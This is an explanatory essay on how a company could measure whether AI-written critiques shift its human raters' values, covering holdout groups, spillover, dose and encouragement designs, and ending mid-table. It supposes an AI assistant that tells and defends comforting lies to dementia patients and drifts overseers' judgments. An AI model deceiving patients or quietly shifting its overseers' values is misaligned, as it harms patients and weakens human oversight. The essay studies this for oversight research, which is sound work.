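Most experiments assume no interference, meaning that one person's outcome does not depend on the treatment other people receive. This is a safe assumption for spectacles, because one person's pair does not affect her neighbour's eyesight. *Designs for Vaccine Studies* explains that the assumption usually fails for infectious diseases, where vaccinating one child can protect another. According to *Causal Diagrams for Interference* (2014), researchers recognised the problem by 1916 but have only recently made progress in estimating effects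 despite it.

For example, children who take deworming pills spread fewer worms, so their untreated classmates catch fewer too. *Deworming and Development* describes a hypothetical trial in which school attendance rises by 8 percentage points among treated children and by 4 among untreated ones. A researcher who subtracts the untreated group's gain from the treated group's gets 4 points, half the true effect on treated children.

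The judges' scores split in the same way:

Total effect = (58 − 53) + (53 − 51) = 5 + 2 = 7 points

The first bracket is the gap and the second is spillover. The statisticians Hudgens and Halloran defined a similar split in 2008. As *The Econometrics of Randomized Experiments* (2016) explains, their direct effect, which corresponds to the gap, is the effect of changing one person's treatment while everyone else's stays the same. Their indirect effect, which corresponds to spillover, is the effect on that person of changing other people's treatment while hers stays the same. *Interference and Sensitivity Analysis* (2015) notes that the two add up to the total effect because the middle number cancels out.

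A vaccine researcher can estimate the indirect effect by including villages where nobody gets the vaccine, but the company has no equivalent. Even if it withheld the critiques from all its raters, everyone else would keep using AI, and the unexposed judges would still encounter the results.

If the company wants to know what would happen if it stopped using critiques, the gap is a better guide than the total effect, because its raters would probably end up near 53. The total effect measures how far AI as a whole has moved the raters, and withdrawing the critiques could not undo all of that.

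### Use at home, hidden or unnoticed

The most direct route is that a judge uses AI after agreeing not to. Studies of online research participants, who work unsupervised for small payments as some raters do, show how common this can be. *Recognising, Anticipating, and Mitigating LLM Pollution of Online Behavioural Research* (Rilla, Werner and colleagues, 2025) cites a survey from summer 2024 in which about a third of respondents said they had used language models to answer open-ended questions. It also cites a study in which up to 24% of online workers used a model despite being explicitly asked not to.

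In a pilot by Rilla and colleagues, 45% of participants copied or pasted text on a page with an open-ended question, which suggests AI use but does not prove it. For the main study, the researchers blocked pasting, checked for bots, and hid an instruction in white text that only software would read. About 5% of participants still tried to copy or paste. A few people who had passed every check gave identical nonsensical answers, so the checks probably missed some AI use.

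Those participants had to avoid AI for the length of one study. A holdout judge would have to avoid it for ten months, even when writing a difficult letter to her landlord. She may not want to cheat on the company's test but still see no harm in using a chatbot for something unrelated to work.

An honest judge could also use AI without noticing. Her search engine may put an AI-written summary above the links, her phone may suggest replies to her messages, and the assistant on her bank's website may be a chatbot. The experiments with slanted autocomplete suggest that such tools can influence people who don't notice anything wrong. If the company asked its judges only to avoid chatbots, they would still be exposed to most of these tools. A full list of banned features would be long, and software updates would soon make it outdated.

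### News and conversation

A judge who avoided all these tools would still read the news. *AI-Associated Lexical Shifts Across 34 Languages* (2026) compared news writing from 2020–2021 with news writing from 2023–2024, tracking words that AI systems overuse. Use of these words rose in 26 languages and fell in eight, with an average change of +15.1%. Use of comparable words that AI does not favour fell by 4.5% on average. The largest increases were in Romanian (89%) and German (71%).

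These counts do not show how many articles an AI wrote. Some journalists may have had a chatbot edit their drafts, and others may simply have picked up the words from what they read. Either way, AI had some influence on what reached the reader. (The same change is entering the archives from which researchers might later want to reconstruct how people wrote before AI.)

Spontaneous speech is better evidence than writing of AI's influence on people themselves, because nobody can paste a chatbot's words into a live conversation. Yakura, Lopez-Lopez and colleagues (2024) looked for this influence in *Empirical Evidence of Large Language Model's Influence on Human Spoken Communication*, a study they have since extended to podcasts from as late as April 2026. They had ChatGPT's models edit thousands of human texts to find out which words the models use more than people do, then counted those words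 in more than 800,000 podcast episodes, keeping only conversations that sounded unscripted.

One study estimated how often people would have used words like "delve" if ChatGPT had never been released. It did this by combining the frequencies of other words that ChatGPT does not favour and that had followed a similar trend before the release. From 13 to 18 months after the release, speakers on science and technology podcasts used "delve" about 44% more than estimated. Of the 36 words ChatGPT favoured most, 28 became more common, although the increase was statistically clear for only 13. On sports podcasts, the use of "delve" declined slightly.

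The comparison words work like a holdout group and have the same weakness, since ChatGPT may have changed their use too. Yakura and colleagues excluded close synonyms for this reason, but they concede that ChatGPT could have affected the remaining words in less obvious ways.

One experiment tested whether talking to a chatbot is enough to change how a person speaks. In it, 496 people played a picture-guessing game with a chatbot that secretly used only one word from each pair of synonyms, such as "mug" instead of "cup". After three minutes of unrelated puzzles, the participants described new pictures aloud with no chatbot present. They used the chatbot's word 58% of the time and the alternative 23% of the time. Only 15 participants had noticed anything odd about the chatbot's vocabulary.

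People who pick up words in this way can pass them on to others who have never used a chatbot. Yakura and colleagues simulated a social network in which one source never changes its preferred word. When the source had many connections, its word spread much further than when it was an ordinary member, and it reached people who had no contact with the source. Chatbots are similarly well connected, since a few systems talk with hundreds of millions of people. The simulation shows that such spread is possible but does not measure how much of it happens.

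Words also spread much more easily than moral judgments. Saying "mug" takes no effort and contradicts no belief, while a judge who thinks lying to a widow is wrong has reasons to resist being persuaded otherwise. But her sister may get the argument for the comforting lie from a chatbot, come to believe it sincerely, and repeat it to her. The judge will probably treat it as her sister's opinion, and a survey about her own AI use would not detect the influence.

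### Institutions that have changed

AI can also reach people through what institutions do. Suppose a care home asks a chatbot to draft its guidance on talking to residents with dementia, and the draft recommends going along with their false beliefs. The manager edits the draft and the staff follow it. An unexposed judge visits her father there every week and hears kind, experienced nurses tell widowed residents that their husbands are at the shops. Within months this seems normal to her, although she has read nothing by an AI and talked to nobody about one.

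This influence would be hard to separate from ordinary learning, because the nurses may be right and the judge can see that the residents are calmer. Without AI, the home might have adopted the same guidance two years later. Only the part of her change that would not have happened by now without AI counts as spillover.

Like other institutions, the company can expose both groups of judges to AI output if its managers use AI to write the rating guidelines, summarize staff meetings or choose which cases need discussion. This is the easiest exposure to prevent, because the company can have people do the work instead.

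### Answers that an AI wrote

Raters are exposed to AI through their work, because an AI assistant writes the answers they score. Even a rater who works without critiques, scoring 60 answers a day, five days a week, reads about 12,000 pieces of AI writing between January and October, which makes her one of the most exposed people in the country by the strict definition of exposure.

The answers may influence her even though none of them contains an argument. If the assistant tells the comforting lie in most of the dementia cases she reads, she may come to see it as the usual reply. If the company releases a new model in May that lies more often, both groups will see more lies. Their scores may then rise together, and the gap between them will not show the change.

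The company can keep the unexposed judges on ordinary rating work and accept that its study measures only the effect of the critiques. Or it can take them off rating and bring them in only for the January and October tests, so that they read a few hundred AI answers a year instead of thousands. Using test answers written by people could reduce that number further. But the judges would then have a different job from the exposed raters, who would still spend the year reading about dementia cases. That reading can change a person's views even if people wrote every word, and the company could not tell this effect from the effect of AI.

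### A gap that shrinks as AI spreads

The size of the spillover should depend on saturation, the share of the surrounding population that is exposed. Using saturation alone assumes that only the number of people around a judge who use AI matters, not which people they are. *The Econometrics of Randomized Experiments* describes this as a widely used assumption, without which the number of possible spillover effects becomes unmanageable. The assumption is only roughly true, since a judge's sister probably influences her more than a stranger does.

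In the invented figures below, the exposed judges' score stays at 58 because AI has already had its full effect on their views about comforting lies. The unexposed judges' score moves toward 58 as more of the people and institutions around them use AI.

| Saturation | Exposed | Unexposed | World without AI | Gap | Spillover | Total effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Today | 58 | 53 | 51 | 5 | 2 | 7 |
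| Higher | 58 | 56 | 51 | 2 | 5 | 7 |
| Nearly complete | 58 | 58 | 51 | 0 | 7 | 7 |

In the last row the gap is zero, even though AI has moved everyone by 7 points. The study would become difficult well before the gap reached zero, because the company would need nearly 900 judges in each group to detect a gap of 2 points reliably, compared with 141 for a gap of 5.

Something similar happened in a large American trial of prostate cancer screening. From 1993 to 2001, the trial described in *Mortality Results from a Randomized Prostate-Cancer Screening Trial* (Andriole, Crawford and colleagues, 2009) randomly assigned 76,693 men to either an offer of annual screening or their usual care. The screening included a blood test for prostate-specific antigen (PSA), which was becoming popular, and men in the control group could also get the test from their own doctors. An estimated 40% of the control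 group had it in the first year and 52% in the sixth. After seven years, prostate cancer had killed 50 men in the screening group and 44 in the control group, and the difference in death rates was not statistically significant.

*Reconsidering the Trade-offs of Prostate Cancer Screening* (Shoag, Nyame and colleagues, 2020) points out that nearly 90% of the American trial's control group had had a PSA test, so the trial could not compare screening with no screening. Many people still took the trial's result to mean that screening does not save lives, and Shoag and colleagues think that such misreadings helped bring about a decline in screening. In *Reconciling the Effects of Screening on Prostate Cancer Mortality*, Tsodikov, Gulati and colleagues combined the data with those of a European trial and adjusted for the screening that each control group had received. They estimated that screening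 as the American trial carried it out lowers the risk of dying from prostate cancer by 27% to 32% compared with no screening, though that figure depends on their statistical model.

Contamination of this kind builds up over time. *Prostate-specific antigen testing and opportunistic prostate cancer screening* estimated from English medical records that 10% of men in the control group of a British trial would have had a PSA test outside the trial within five years, 23% within ten and 36% within fifteen. An employer looking for slow value drift has the same problem, because a study long enough to detect the drift also gives AI more time to reach the unexposed judges.

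People in the exposed group can also dilute the comparison if they miss the exposure. According to *Multi-marker risk-based screening for prostate cancer*, 60% of the men assigned to screening in the British trial never received it. Likewise, some exposed raters may ignore the critiques and click straight through to the answers.

### When the gap is too large

In all these cases the measured difference was smaller than the total effect. But the measured difference is a reliable minimum only if spillover moves the unexposed judges in the same direction as AI moves the exposed ones. Unless that holds, the company can't conclude from a 5-point difference that AI has moved its raters by at least 5 points.

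Suppose the public is angry about the chatbot that deceived hospital patients. The exposed raters have read hundreds of careful defences of the comforting lie, so the news doesn't shake them and they still finish at 58. The unexposed judges come to associate such lies with machines and finish at 48, although they would have been at 51 in a world without AI. Spillover is now −3 points:

Total effect = (58 − 48) + (48 − 51) = 10 − 3 = 7 points

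The gap of 10 overstates the total effect. Economists have seen comparable results in job programmes. Miguel and Kremer (2004) mention in *Worms* that such programmes typically leave non-participants worse off, for instance because participants take jobs that others would have got. Comparing the two groups then makes the programme look better than it is.

The use of "delve" in podcasts suggests that a backlash against AI is possible. It peaked around the middle of 2024 and then dropped. In the last six months of the data, speakers on science and technology podcasts used the word 15% less than estimated for a world without ChatGPT, and speakers in a sample covering all kinds of podcast used it 35% less. By then "delve" had become a well-known sign of AI writing, and Yakura and colleagues think speakers may have started to avoid it so as not to sound like a chatbot.

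But newer versions of ChatGPT had also stopped using the word so often, and now use it less than people do. Speakers may have kept imitating the chatbot after its output changed, which would be ordinary spillover, not backlash. The podcasts cannot show which explanation is right. Other words that ChatGPT uses unusually often, such as "meticulous" and "showcase", are still more common than before.

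People can also react to AI without encountering it. Rilla and colleagues use the term "LLM Spillover" for changes in participants' behaviour that occur because they expect AI to be present in a study, even when it isn't. They warn that strict checks for AI use can make this worse by keeping participants thinking about AI. A company that reminded its unexposed judges every week to avoid chatbots might encourage a backlash that would inflate the gap it measures.

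The company could test for backlash by telling judges, at random, that each answer was written by a nurse or by a chatbot. If the unexposed judges marked down the comforting lie mainly when it was labelled as a chatbot's, they would be reacting to AI rather than to the lie. The company would have to tell the judges about the false labels afterwards.

### Keeping a whole community apart

AI often reaches a judge through the people around them, so one answer is to keep all of those people away from AI too. Miguel and Kremer did the equivalent in a deworming study by assigning treatment to whole schools. Earlier trials had given pills to some children in a school and a placebo to others. In one of them, heavy whipworm infections fell by 95% in the treated group and by 43% in the placebo group. Some of the placebo group's drop may be regression to the mean, because the trial had selected children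 with heavy infections, but reduced transmission at school could also explain it.

Miguel and Kremer instead studied a programme that treated whole schools. It divided 75 Kenyan primary schools at random into three groups, which started treatment in 1998, 1999 and 2001. Comparing schools already in the programme with those still waiting captured the benefit to untreated classmates as well as to children who took the pills. Absence from school fell by at least a quarter.

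This design relies on partial interference, the assumption that people affect others in their own group but not in other groups. *Maternal and child health intervention to promote behaviour change*, a trial in Honduras, made the same assumption about villages. It estimated the total effect by comparing treated households with households in villages that had no programme, and the direct effect by comparing treated and untreated households in the same village.

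In Kenya the assumption did not quite hold, because health and attendance also improved in neighbouring schools. Miguel and Kremer could estimate this effect because, by chance, some schools had more treated pupils nearby than others. Another team later re-analysed the data and corrected errors. *The Case for Mass Treatment of Intestinal Helminths in Endemic Areas*, which defends the original study, argues that the main findings still hold, including the benefit to untreated children nearby.

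One of the parasites also spreads through the water of Lake Victoria, so children from distant schools can infect each other by bathing at the same spot. AI influence also spreads both locally and over long distances. If the company moved its unexposed judges to a separate office, they would no longer hear about the critiques over lunch. But they would still read the same newspapers as everyone else, even if the office were in another town.

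Towns have occasionally gone without a new medium by accident. In *The Impact of Television* (1986), the psychologist Tannis MacBeth Williams and her colleagues studied a Canadian town they called Notel, which had no television because the signal in its valley was too poor. Shortly before reception arrived in 1973, they tested its residents and those of two similar towns that already had television. They repeated the tests two years later and found that Notel's children had become more aggressive in the playground.

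Notel's residents lacked television because of the town's location, not by choice, so they were much like people in nearby towns and made a good comparison group. But the researchers could not keep television out, and the town had it by the second round of tests. An employer would have more trouble finding a similar town without AI, because AI arrives through ordinary phones and internet connections, and a town that lacks those differs from other towns in many other ways.

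Communities that refuse technology on principle last much longer as holdout groups. The Old Order Amish in North America have kept many modern devices out of their homes for generations, but they have done so because of their values, which is a serious drawback in a study of values. An Amish farmer and a rater in a city would probably disagree about lying long before either of them used a chatbot, and there is little reason to expect their opinions to change in parallel afterwards. The Amish are also not completely cut off, since they do business with their neighbours and go to hospitals that may use AI.

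For most employers, individual judges in ordinary towns are more practical than whole communities. An employer can recruit enough of them and assign them at random, but has to accept that some AI influence will reach them through other people. Less would reach them through conversation if whole communities took part, but a study would need many communities, since a single one might drift for local reasons. The employer would also need the consent of everyone in them, including thousands of people who have nothing to do with rating. A compromise is to recruit judges together with their households, which would cover the people they talk to most.

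### Measuring how much gets through

If the company cannot keep AI from reaching its judges, it can try to find out how much did, most simply by asking them. The American screening trial surveyed a new random sample of 1% of its participants every year or two, so that nobody had to answer the same questions repeatedly. With 200 unexposed judges, 1% would be only two people, so the company would have to question a much larger share each time.

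Measured contamination depends heavily on how the question is worded. The trial's 2009 report counted a PSA test as contamination only if it had taken place in the previous year as part of a routine physical examination. That definition gave the figure of 52%, but nearly 90% of the control group had a test at some point. OncLive's *Task Force PSA Recommendations Challenged Following Analysis* reports that an official American panel cited the 2009 report when it recommended against routine screening in 2012. *Is it time for Canada to revisit its approach to prostate cancer screening?* adds that men in the control group eventually reported higher rates of testing than men in the screening group. A company that asked its judges only whether they had used a chatbot for work in the past month could underestimate their exposure in the same way.

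Judges may also hide their AI use or be unaware of it, so the company needs a second source of evidence. Rilla and colleagues suggest recording typing speed and attempts to paste text, or having people answer aloud in a live video session. These checks can show that a judge took the October test without help, but not whether she used AI at home in June. Rilla and colleagues also note that, even for a single task, self-reports, behavioural signs and AI-text detectors have produced different estimates of how many people used AI.

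The company could use word choice to test whether anything from the critiques reaches the unexposed judges. Adapting the experiment by Yakura and colleagues, it could list pairs of similar words, such as "soothing" and "comforting", pick one from each pair at random, and have the critiques use only that one. It would record all the judges explaining their ratings aloud in January and October. If the unexposed judges had begun to prefer the chosen words, something from the critiques had probably reached them through colleagues. The test would cover only the company's own critiques, not AI in general, and judges can pick up a word without the opinion that came with it. If the words had not spread, that would be weak evidence that the opinions hadn't either.

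If the company measured how much each group has been exposed to AI, it could try to estimate the missing 51. Tsodikov and colleagues did something similar for screening. They measured how much screening each group had actually had by using lead time, the number of years by which screening brings a diagnosis forward. Each extra year was associated with a 7% to 9% lower risk of death, which let them estimate what would have happened without screening.

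For the judges, the measure might be weekly hours of contact with AI material. If the exposed judges have 35 hours and the unexposed judges have 10, the extra 25 hours produce the 5-point gap, or 0.2 points per hour. At that rate, removing the remaining 10 hours would lower the unexposed judges' score by 2 points, from 53 to 51.

This calculation assumes that every hour of AI contact has the same effect, whether the judge spends it reading a critique, skimming a news article or talking to a sister who uses a chatbot. If the first few hours matter more than the later ones, the spillover is larger than 2 points and the company will underestimate the total effect. No measure of AI contact is as well understood as lead time is for screening. Tsodikov and colleagues could also check their model against the European trial, whose control group had much less screening, and they found no evidence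 that the effect of screening differed between the two trials. To make a similar check, the company would need a second study with less contaminated judges, or would have to vary its judges' exposure deliberately.

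## Varying exposure instead of preventing it

A company can randomly choose which of its judges get more exposure to AI at work, instead of finding judges who live without it. The judges can all use chatbots at home and read AI-written news. Such a study is much easier to staff than a holdout, but it measures only the effect of the extra exposure.

### Why people's own choices mislead

The simplest approach would be to log how many hours each rater spends with critiques and check whether the heavy users' scores moved further, but if raters choose their own hours, this can't establish that the critiques caused the difference. A four-week trial by OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab had the same limitation. Fang, Liu and colleagues (*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*, 2025) randomly assigned 981 people a text or voice version of ChatGPT and a type of topic, and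 asked them to talk to it for at least five minutes a day. Participants decided how long to talk, and their daily averages ranged from 1 minute to almost 28. Those who talked longer ended the month lonelier and more dependent on the chatbot, even after the researchers allowed for their initial loneliness.

Long conversations may have made people lonelier, or lonely people may have wanted longer conversations. Adjusting for how lonely people were at the start only partly solves this. A participant whose best friend moves away in the second week may become lonelier and also chat more, and her first questionnaire can't reflect that. Fang and colleagues say they cannot establish causation. They also had no group without a chatbot, so they could not tell whether changes in the average came from the chatbot or from the time of year.

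The amount of use also depended on the version. People with the more expressive voice averaged 6.2 minutes a day, and people with text averaged 4.4. Someone who uses the text version for ten minutes a day is therefore more unusual than someone who uses the voice version for that long, so comparing the two partly means comparing different kinds of people.

Raters could produce the same confusion. A rater who already thinks comforting lies are kind may enjoy critiques that agree with her and read more of them. Her values would then have caused her long hours, although in the log it would look as if the hours had caused her values.

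### Randomizing the amount

Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, randomly assigned 625 American ChatGPT users to go without AI assistants for either two weeks or one day. A browser extension blocked 36 AI services, and the researchers checked participants' ChatGPT accounts for messages sent from other devices. Compared with the one-day break, the two-week break reduced loneliness by about a tenth of a standard deviation and increased the number of people participants met in person.

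Giving the control group a one-day break made the two assignments more alike. The researchers hoped this would discourage people from giving the expected answers and keep dropout similar in both groups, but 14% of the two-week group and 26% of the one-day group missed the final survey. Pay may explain the difference, because people could earn $80 for completing the long break and less than $6 for the short one. An employer that paid raters to give up AI could easily create the same imbalance.

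Zhao and colleagues did not find that the heaviest users benefited most from stopping, as would be expected if every minute with a chatbot made people lonelier by the same amount. People who had held a ChatGPT account for longer did benefit more, which suggests that years of use may matter more than minutes per day, although people also choose when to open an account. The trials recruited different people for different tasks, so these results don't refute the pattern that Fang and colleagues observed. Still, how much people choose to use AI is a risky basis for predicting the effect of removing it.

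Dose can also vary in strength instead of time. In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) adjusted a model's internal activity to make five versions, ranging from cold and formal to very warm and friendly. They randomly assigned 2,028 British adults to talk to one version every weekday for four weeks. Participants found moderately warm versions the most appealing and became most attached to them, while the warmest did less well. The company could vary how firmly its critiques take a side. The firmest critiques might not be the most persuasive, because raters may resist if they feel pushed too hard.

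The shape of the relationship matters because the company has to extrapolate to a dose that nobody received. Suppose it randomly gives raters 5, 15 or 25 hours of critiques a week. The invented scores below show two possible results:

| Weekly hours of critiques | Score if every hour counts equally | Score if the first hours matter most |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (nobody in the study) | 53 | 53 |
| 5 | 54 | 57 |
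| 15 | 56 | 58 |
| 25 | 58 | 58 |

If every hour has the same effect, a straight line through the three groups, extended to zero hours, gives the correct baseline of 53. If the first hours have the most effect, the line gives about 57, and the company would conclude that 25 hours of critiques move raters by little more than 1 point, when the true effect is 5. Adding a group with only one hour a week would help reveal the bend.

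### Developers who would not work without AI

Randomizing the amount of AI use still means telling some raters to use less AI than they want, and many developers in a METR study refused to do this. An earlier METR study, in early 2025, paid developers $150 an hour and found that AI made tasks take 19% longer. The later study paid $50 an hour and estimated that AI shortened tasks by 18% for developers returning from the first study and by 4% for new ones. Neither of these later estimates was statistically distinguishable from zero, and METR considers them unreliable because of the refusals.

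METR has since listed six other ways to study the question. It is considering shorter and better-paid experiments, as well as giving developers fixed tasks so that they can't hold back the ones they would hate to do without AI. Raters already work this way, because the company decides which answers they score. Three other options are analysing records of real AI use, asking better survey questions, and testing AI systems on their own. Testing AI systems on their own would not measure changes in people, and the other two would still let people make their own choices.

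METR's remaining option is to have each developer use AI for everything or for nothing, instead of switching between the two from task to task. It expects this to ease the problem of missing tasks but to drive away more developers and give less precise results. A study of value drift can't avoid these drawbacks. If the company showed critiques for some answers and hid them for others, a rater would carry what she learned from one critique over to the next answer. Switching could measure the immediate influence of a visible critique, but her ratings of both kinds of answer would contain the same drift.

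### Nudging people and leaving them the choice

An encouragement design avoids refusals because it forces nobody to do anything. The company randomizes only a nudge towards or away from AI use. Suppose it makes critiques optional and gives a random half of its raters an invitation, a short training session and weekly reminders. In the encouraged half, 70% of raters use critiques, compared with 40% in the other half. By October, the encouraged half scores the comforting lie 1.5 points higher on average.

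The company should not compare users with non-users, because they chose for themselves. It compares the two halves, including everyone in each. Random assignment gives both halves the same mix of people:

| Kind of rater | Share | Uses critiques without the nudge | Uses critiques with the nudge | Effect of the nudge on score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Would use them anyway | 40% | Yes | Yes | 0 |
| Uses them only if encouraged | 30% | No | Yes | 5 |
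| Would not use them either way | 30% | No | No | 0 |

The nudge changes the behaviour of only 30% of raters, so those raters must account for the whole 1.5-point difference:

Effect on raters who respond = 1.5 / (0.70 − 0.40) = 5 points

Economists call this the local average treatment effect, "local" because it applies only to people who respond to the nudge. Researchers already use the calculation to study AI. In *Directional AI Advice* (2026), a healthcare experiment, only 17.1% of the patients who could use a chatbot did so. The estimated effects of using it were therefore about five times larger than the effects of having access.

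Cui, Demirer and colleagues (2025), in *The Effects of Generative AI on High-Skilled Work*, analysed an experiment in which Microsoft emailed about half of 1,746 developers an invitation to try the coding assistant GitHub Copilot. Almost none of the others had access at first. Only 8.5% of the invited developers signed up within two weeks, but two reminders about five months later raised this to 42.5%. Microsoft then ended the experiment early because developers in the control group wanted Copilot too.

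### The price in precision

Dividing the difference in scores by 0.30 also divides the random error by 0.30, which makes the error more than three times as large. To compensate, the company needs about 1 / 0.30² ≈ 11 times as many judges. Detecting a 5-point effect would take 141 judges per group if the company controlled exposure completely, but an encouragement design needs about 1,570 per group, or more than 3,100 in total. Few companies are likely to have that many raters working on one product.

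A stronger nudge greatly reduces the number of judges needed. If the nudge increased use by about 8 percentage points, as Microsoft's did before its reminders, the company would need about 22,000 judges per group. With the increase Microsoft achieved after the reminders, it would need about 800. The company may therefore do better to spend money on improving reminders than on adding judges.

The difference in use also has to last if the company wants to detect slow drift. After Microsoft gave everyone access, use in the control group rose quickly, reaching 64.0% by January 2024, compared with 75.6% in the invited group. With a difference that small, detecting drift would require more than 10,000 judges per group.

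Cui and colleagues combined the Microsoft results with experiments at two other companies, for a total of 4,867 developers. They estimated that Copilot raised the number of completed tasks by 26%. Even with that many developers, the 95% confidence interval was wide, from about 6% to 46%.

### Whether the nudge works only through AI use

The calculation assumes that the nudge affects scores only by changing who uses critiques. *Generative AI in Action* (2026), a field experiment in customer service at the Chinese company Alibaba, calls this the no-direct-effect condition. Random access to a tool may satisfy it fairly well when the outcome is how fast someone answers customers. The condition is harder to satisfy when the outcome is someone's values, because the invitation also conveys a message about AI that could influence those values directly.

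If the company's email praises the critiques as wise and humane, a rater who reads only the email may still become slightly more accepting of the kind of lie the critiques defend. If the email alone raised every encouraged rater's score by 0.5 points, the difference between the halves would be 2 points and the estimated effect 6.7. The division used to estimate the effect more than triples any such error.

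Reminders can also lead raters who would have used critiques anyway to read twice as many. The calculation treats these raters as unaffected, so any change in their scores inflates the estimate for everyone else. The company can watch for this by logging how much each rater reads.

A plain nudge is safer than a persuasive one, because persuasion could itself change raters' scores. The company could open the critique panel automatically for some raters and make others click a button, without sending either group any message about AI. If it has to use messages, it could also send them to some raters whose software can't display critiques. Any change the messages caused in those raters' scores couldn't have come from critiques.

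### Raters who do the opposite

The calculation also assumes that nobody does the opposite of what the nudge encourages. A rater who resents managers pushing AI might use critiques if left alone but stop once the reminders begin. If the nudge persuades 35% of raters to start and leads 5% to stop, the net increase is still 30 percentage points.

If critiques would move both kinds of rater by 5 points, the estimate remains correct. But if they would move the rebellious raters by 15 points, the difference between the halves would be 0.35 × 5 − 0.05 × 15 = 1 point, and the estimate would be only 3.3. The company can't identify individual rebellious raters, since it never sees the same rater both with and without encouragement. It can check whether encouragement lowered use in particular groups, such as raters who said in January that they distrusted AI.

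### Results for the undecided

Even when both assumptions hold, the 5 points apply only to raters who use critiques because of the nudge. Cui and colleagues note that such people could benefit from AI more or less than average. In their example, junior developers who still read every email might be the most likely to respond to it and also benefit the most from AI.

For overseers, this restriction may leave out the most important cases. The 40% who use critiques without encouragement have probably had the most exposure and may have drifted furthest, but they contribute nothing to the estimate. METR's reluctant developers would probably agree to join an encouragement study because they could keep using AI, but most of them would be in that 40%.

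To learn about enthusiasts, the company would have to nudge them away from AI, for example by paying some raters for each week without critiques. Zhao and colleagues recruited people willing to stop using AI for $40 a week, and 81% of the two-week participants who completed the final survey had avoided it throughout. Someone who depends heavily on AI might want much more. A very large payment could also lead her to think the company considers critiques harmful, which might directly change her ratings.

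### Randomizing teams, then people

Hudgens and Halloran, who defined direct and indirect effects, also proposed a way to measure spillover between colleagues, which is to randomize twice. The company first chooses at random which teams will have high saturation, with critiques for eight of every ten members, and which will have low saturation, with critiques for two of every ten. It then chooses at random who gets them within each team. *Optimizing Randomized and Deterministic Saturation Designs under Interference* (2022) uses the term "randomized saturation design" for any experiment of this type. The October scores below are invented:

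| Teams | Members with critiques | Members without critiques |
|---|---|---|
| High saturation (80%) | 58 | 55 |
| Low saturation (20%) | 57 | 52 |

In the high-saturation teams, members with critiques score 3 points higher than teammates without them. But those teammates score 3 points higher than members without critiques in the low-saturation teams, because more of the people on their teams are exposed. The two effects total 6 points, so comparing members only within the high-saturation teams would leave out half of the influence.

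Hudgens and Halloran illustrated their method with a hypothetical cholera vaccine trial based on real data, in which some communities vaccinated 50% of people and others 30%. According to the figures in *Interference and Sensitivity Analysis*, more than two-thirds of the combined effect at 50% coverage came from other people's vaccinations.

*Identifying Treatment and Spillover Effects Using Exposure Contrasts* (2024) calls such a combined figure a total effect, whichever two saturation levels are compared. *Simulations for designing and interpreting intervention trials in infectious diseases* instead measures the total effect against a population in which nobody is vaccinated. The company's 6 points are a total effect only in the first sense, because they compare its raters with people in low-saturation teams, who still have a few exposed colleagues and live in a society full of AI.

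Managers may care more about the whole-team average, which is 57.4 at high saturation and 53.0 at low. *Analyzing two-stage experiments in the presence of interference* (2016) warns that such a comparison is meaningful only for the particular way the researchers assigned treatment. If the company had given critiques to 70% of members in some teams and 30% in others, it would have measured a different effect.

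### When teams influence each other

Like the deworming study, a two-stage study assumes partial interference, meaning that people can influence others in their own group but not in other groups. Raters grouped by building might come close to meeting this assumption, but raters who work remotely and use one company-wide chat channel would not.

Researchers also usually assume that only saturation matters, not which teammates are exposed. *Statistical Inference and Power Analysis for Direct and Spillover Effects* (2020) explains that researchers can estimate the effects without this assumption, but then have no valid way to calculate the margin of error.

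Small teams can also make the comparison misleading if raters influence one another. *Randomization for the susceptibility effect of an infectious disease intervention* (2018) shows that a treatment that protects people and makes them less infectious can still look harmful under the Hudgens and Halloran design. For example, raters might work in pairs, with exactly one rater in each pair receiving critiques. The exposed rater reads the case for the comforting lie and moves 2 points. She then explains it to her partner, who trusts a colleague more than a machine and moves 4. The company would find that raters with critiques had moved less than those without, even though the AI had started both changes. This distortion is usually smaller in larger teams, because whether one rater has critiques hardly changes how many of her colleagues have them.

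Detecting the 3-point spillover in the example would take about 2,450 raters, even if teammates were no more alike than strangers. The number also depends on the saturation levels. *Spillover Effects in Experimental Data* (2020) describes a design that treats two-thirds of the people in half of the groups and one-third in the rest. This would leave more people without critiques in the high-saturation teams, but the two sets of teams would differ less in saturation. If spillover grows in proportion to saturation, the company would then need about 5,700 raters.

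According to *Defining and Estimating Outcomes Directly Averted by a Vaccination Program*, researchers rarely conduct two-stage trials. The Honduran trial that randomized villages and then households is one exception. A company with 500 raters could probably detect spillover within its teams only if it were very large.

### Lessons from studies that measure AI's help

The closest practical experience comes from human uplift studies, which measure how much access to AI changes people's performance on a task. For *RCTs & Human Uplift Studies* (2026), Paskov, Wei and colleagues interviewed 16 experts who had run such studies in fields including biosecurity, cybersecurity and education. One expert expected much more cheating than in a drug trial, because patients usually can't get the trial drug elsewhere, while anyone with an internet connection can find a chatbot. Short, strict studies keep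 AI out more easily, but the experts warned that they may not resemble ordinary use.

Models also change while a study is running. One expert noticed that a model had started refusing more requests after an update not reflected in its version name. Paskov and colleagues explain that the comparison can remain fair if an update reaches all participants equally, but it then measures the effect of a changing system. A company that makes its own critiques could keep using one version until October, but its results would then describe a model it may already have replaced.

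The experts suggested lending participants restricted laptops, blocking AI websites and scheduling the groups at different times. Some also recommended an "amnesty" after the study, when people can admit without penalty that they used AI, so that researchers can exclude their data.

A company studying overseers should instead keep everyone in their original group, and it can treat the instruction to avoid AI as a strong nudge. Suppose all the exposed judges use AI and 20% of the judges who should avoid it admit to using it just as much. If the measured gap between the groups is 4 points, the effect on those who followed their assignment is 4 / (1.00 − 0.20) = 5 points. This correction depends on honest answers, which the amnesty makes more likely.

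One expert thought researchers should make more use of staggered introductions, in which everybody gets the technology but at different times. Companies often release tools in stages anyway, so randomizing the order adds little work. At one of the companies that Cui and colleagues studied, 3,054 developers received access to Copilot in random order, but the last teams waited only about six weeks. The estimated increase in completed tasks was 54%, with a standard error of 43 percentage points, so the result was almost useless on its own. To detect slow drift, a company would have to make some raters wait many months, and those raters would be a holdout group until they received access.

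Paskov and colleagues conclude that important decisions should rest on several studies with different designs. This makes sense for overseers because the designs tend to fail for different reasons. A badly worded email can distort an encouragement study but not one that assigns hours of critiques. If both studies gave similar results, the company could trust them more, though the results would describe different people.

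### The effect that everyone shares

Each design measures the effect of whatever the company varies:

| Design | What chance decides | What the company can estimate |
|---|---|---|
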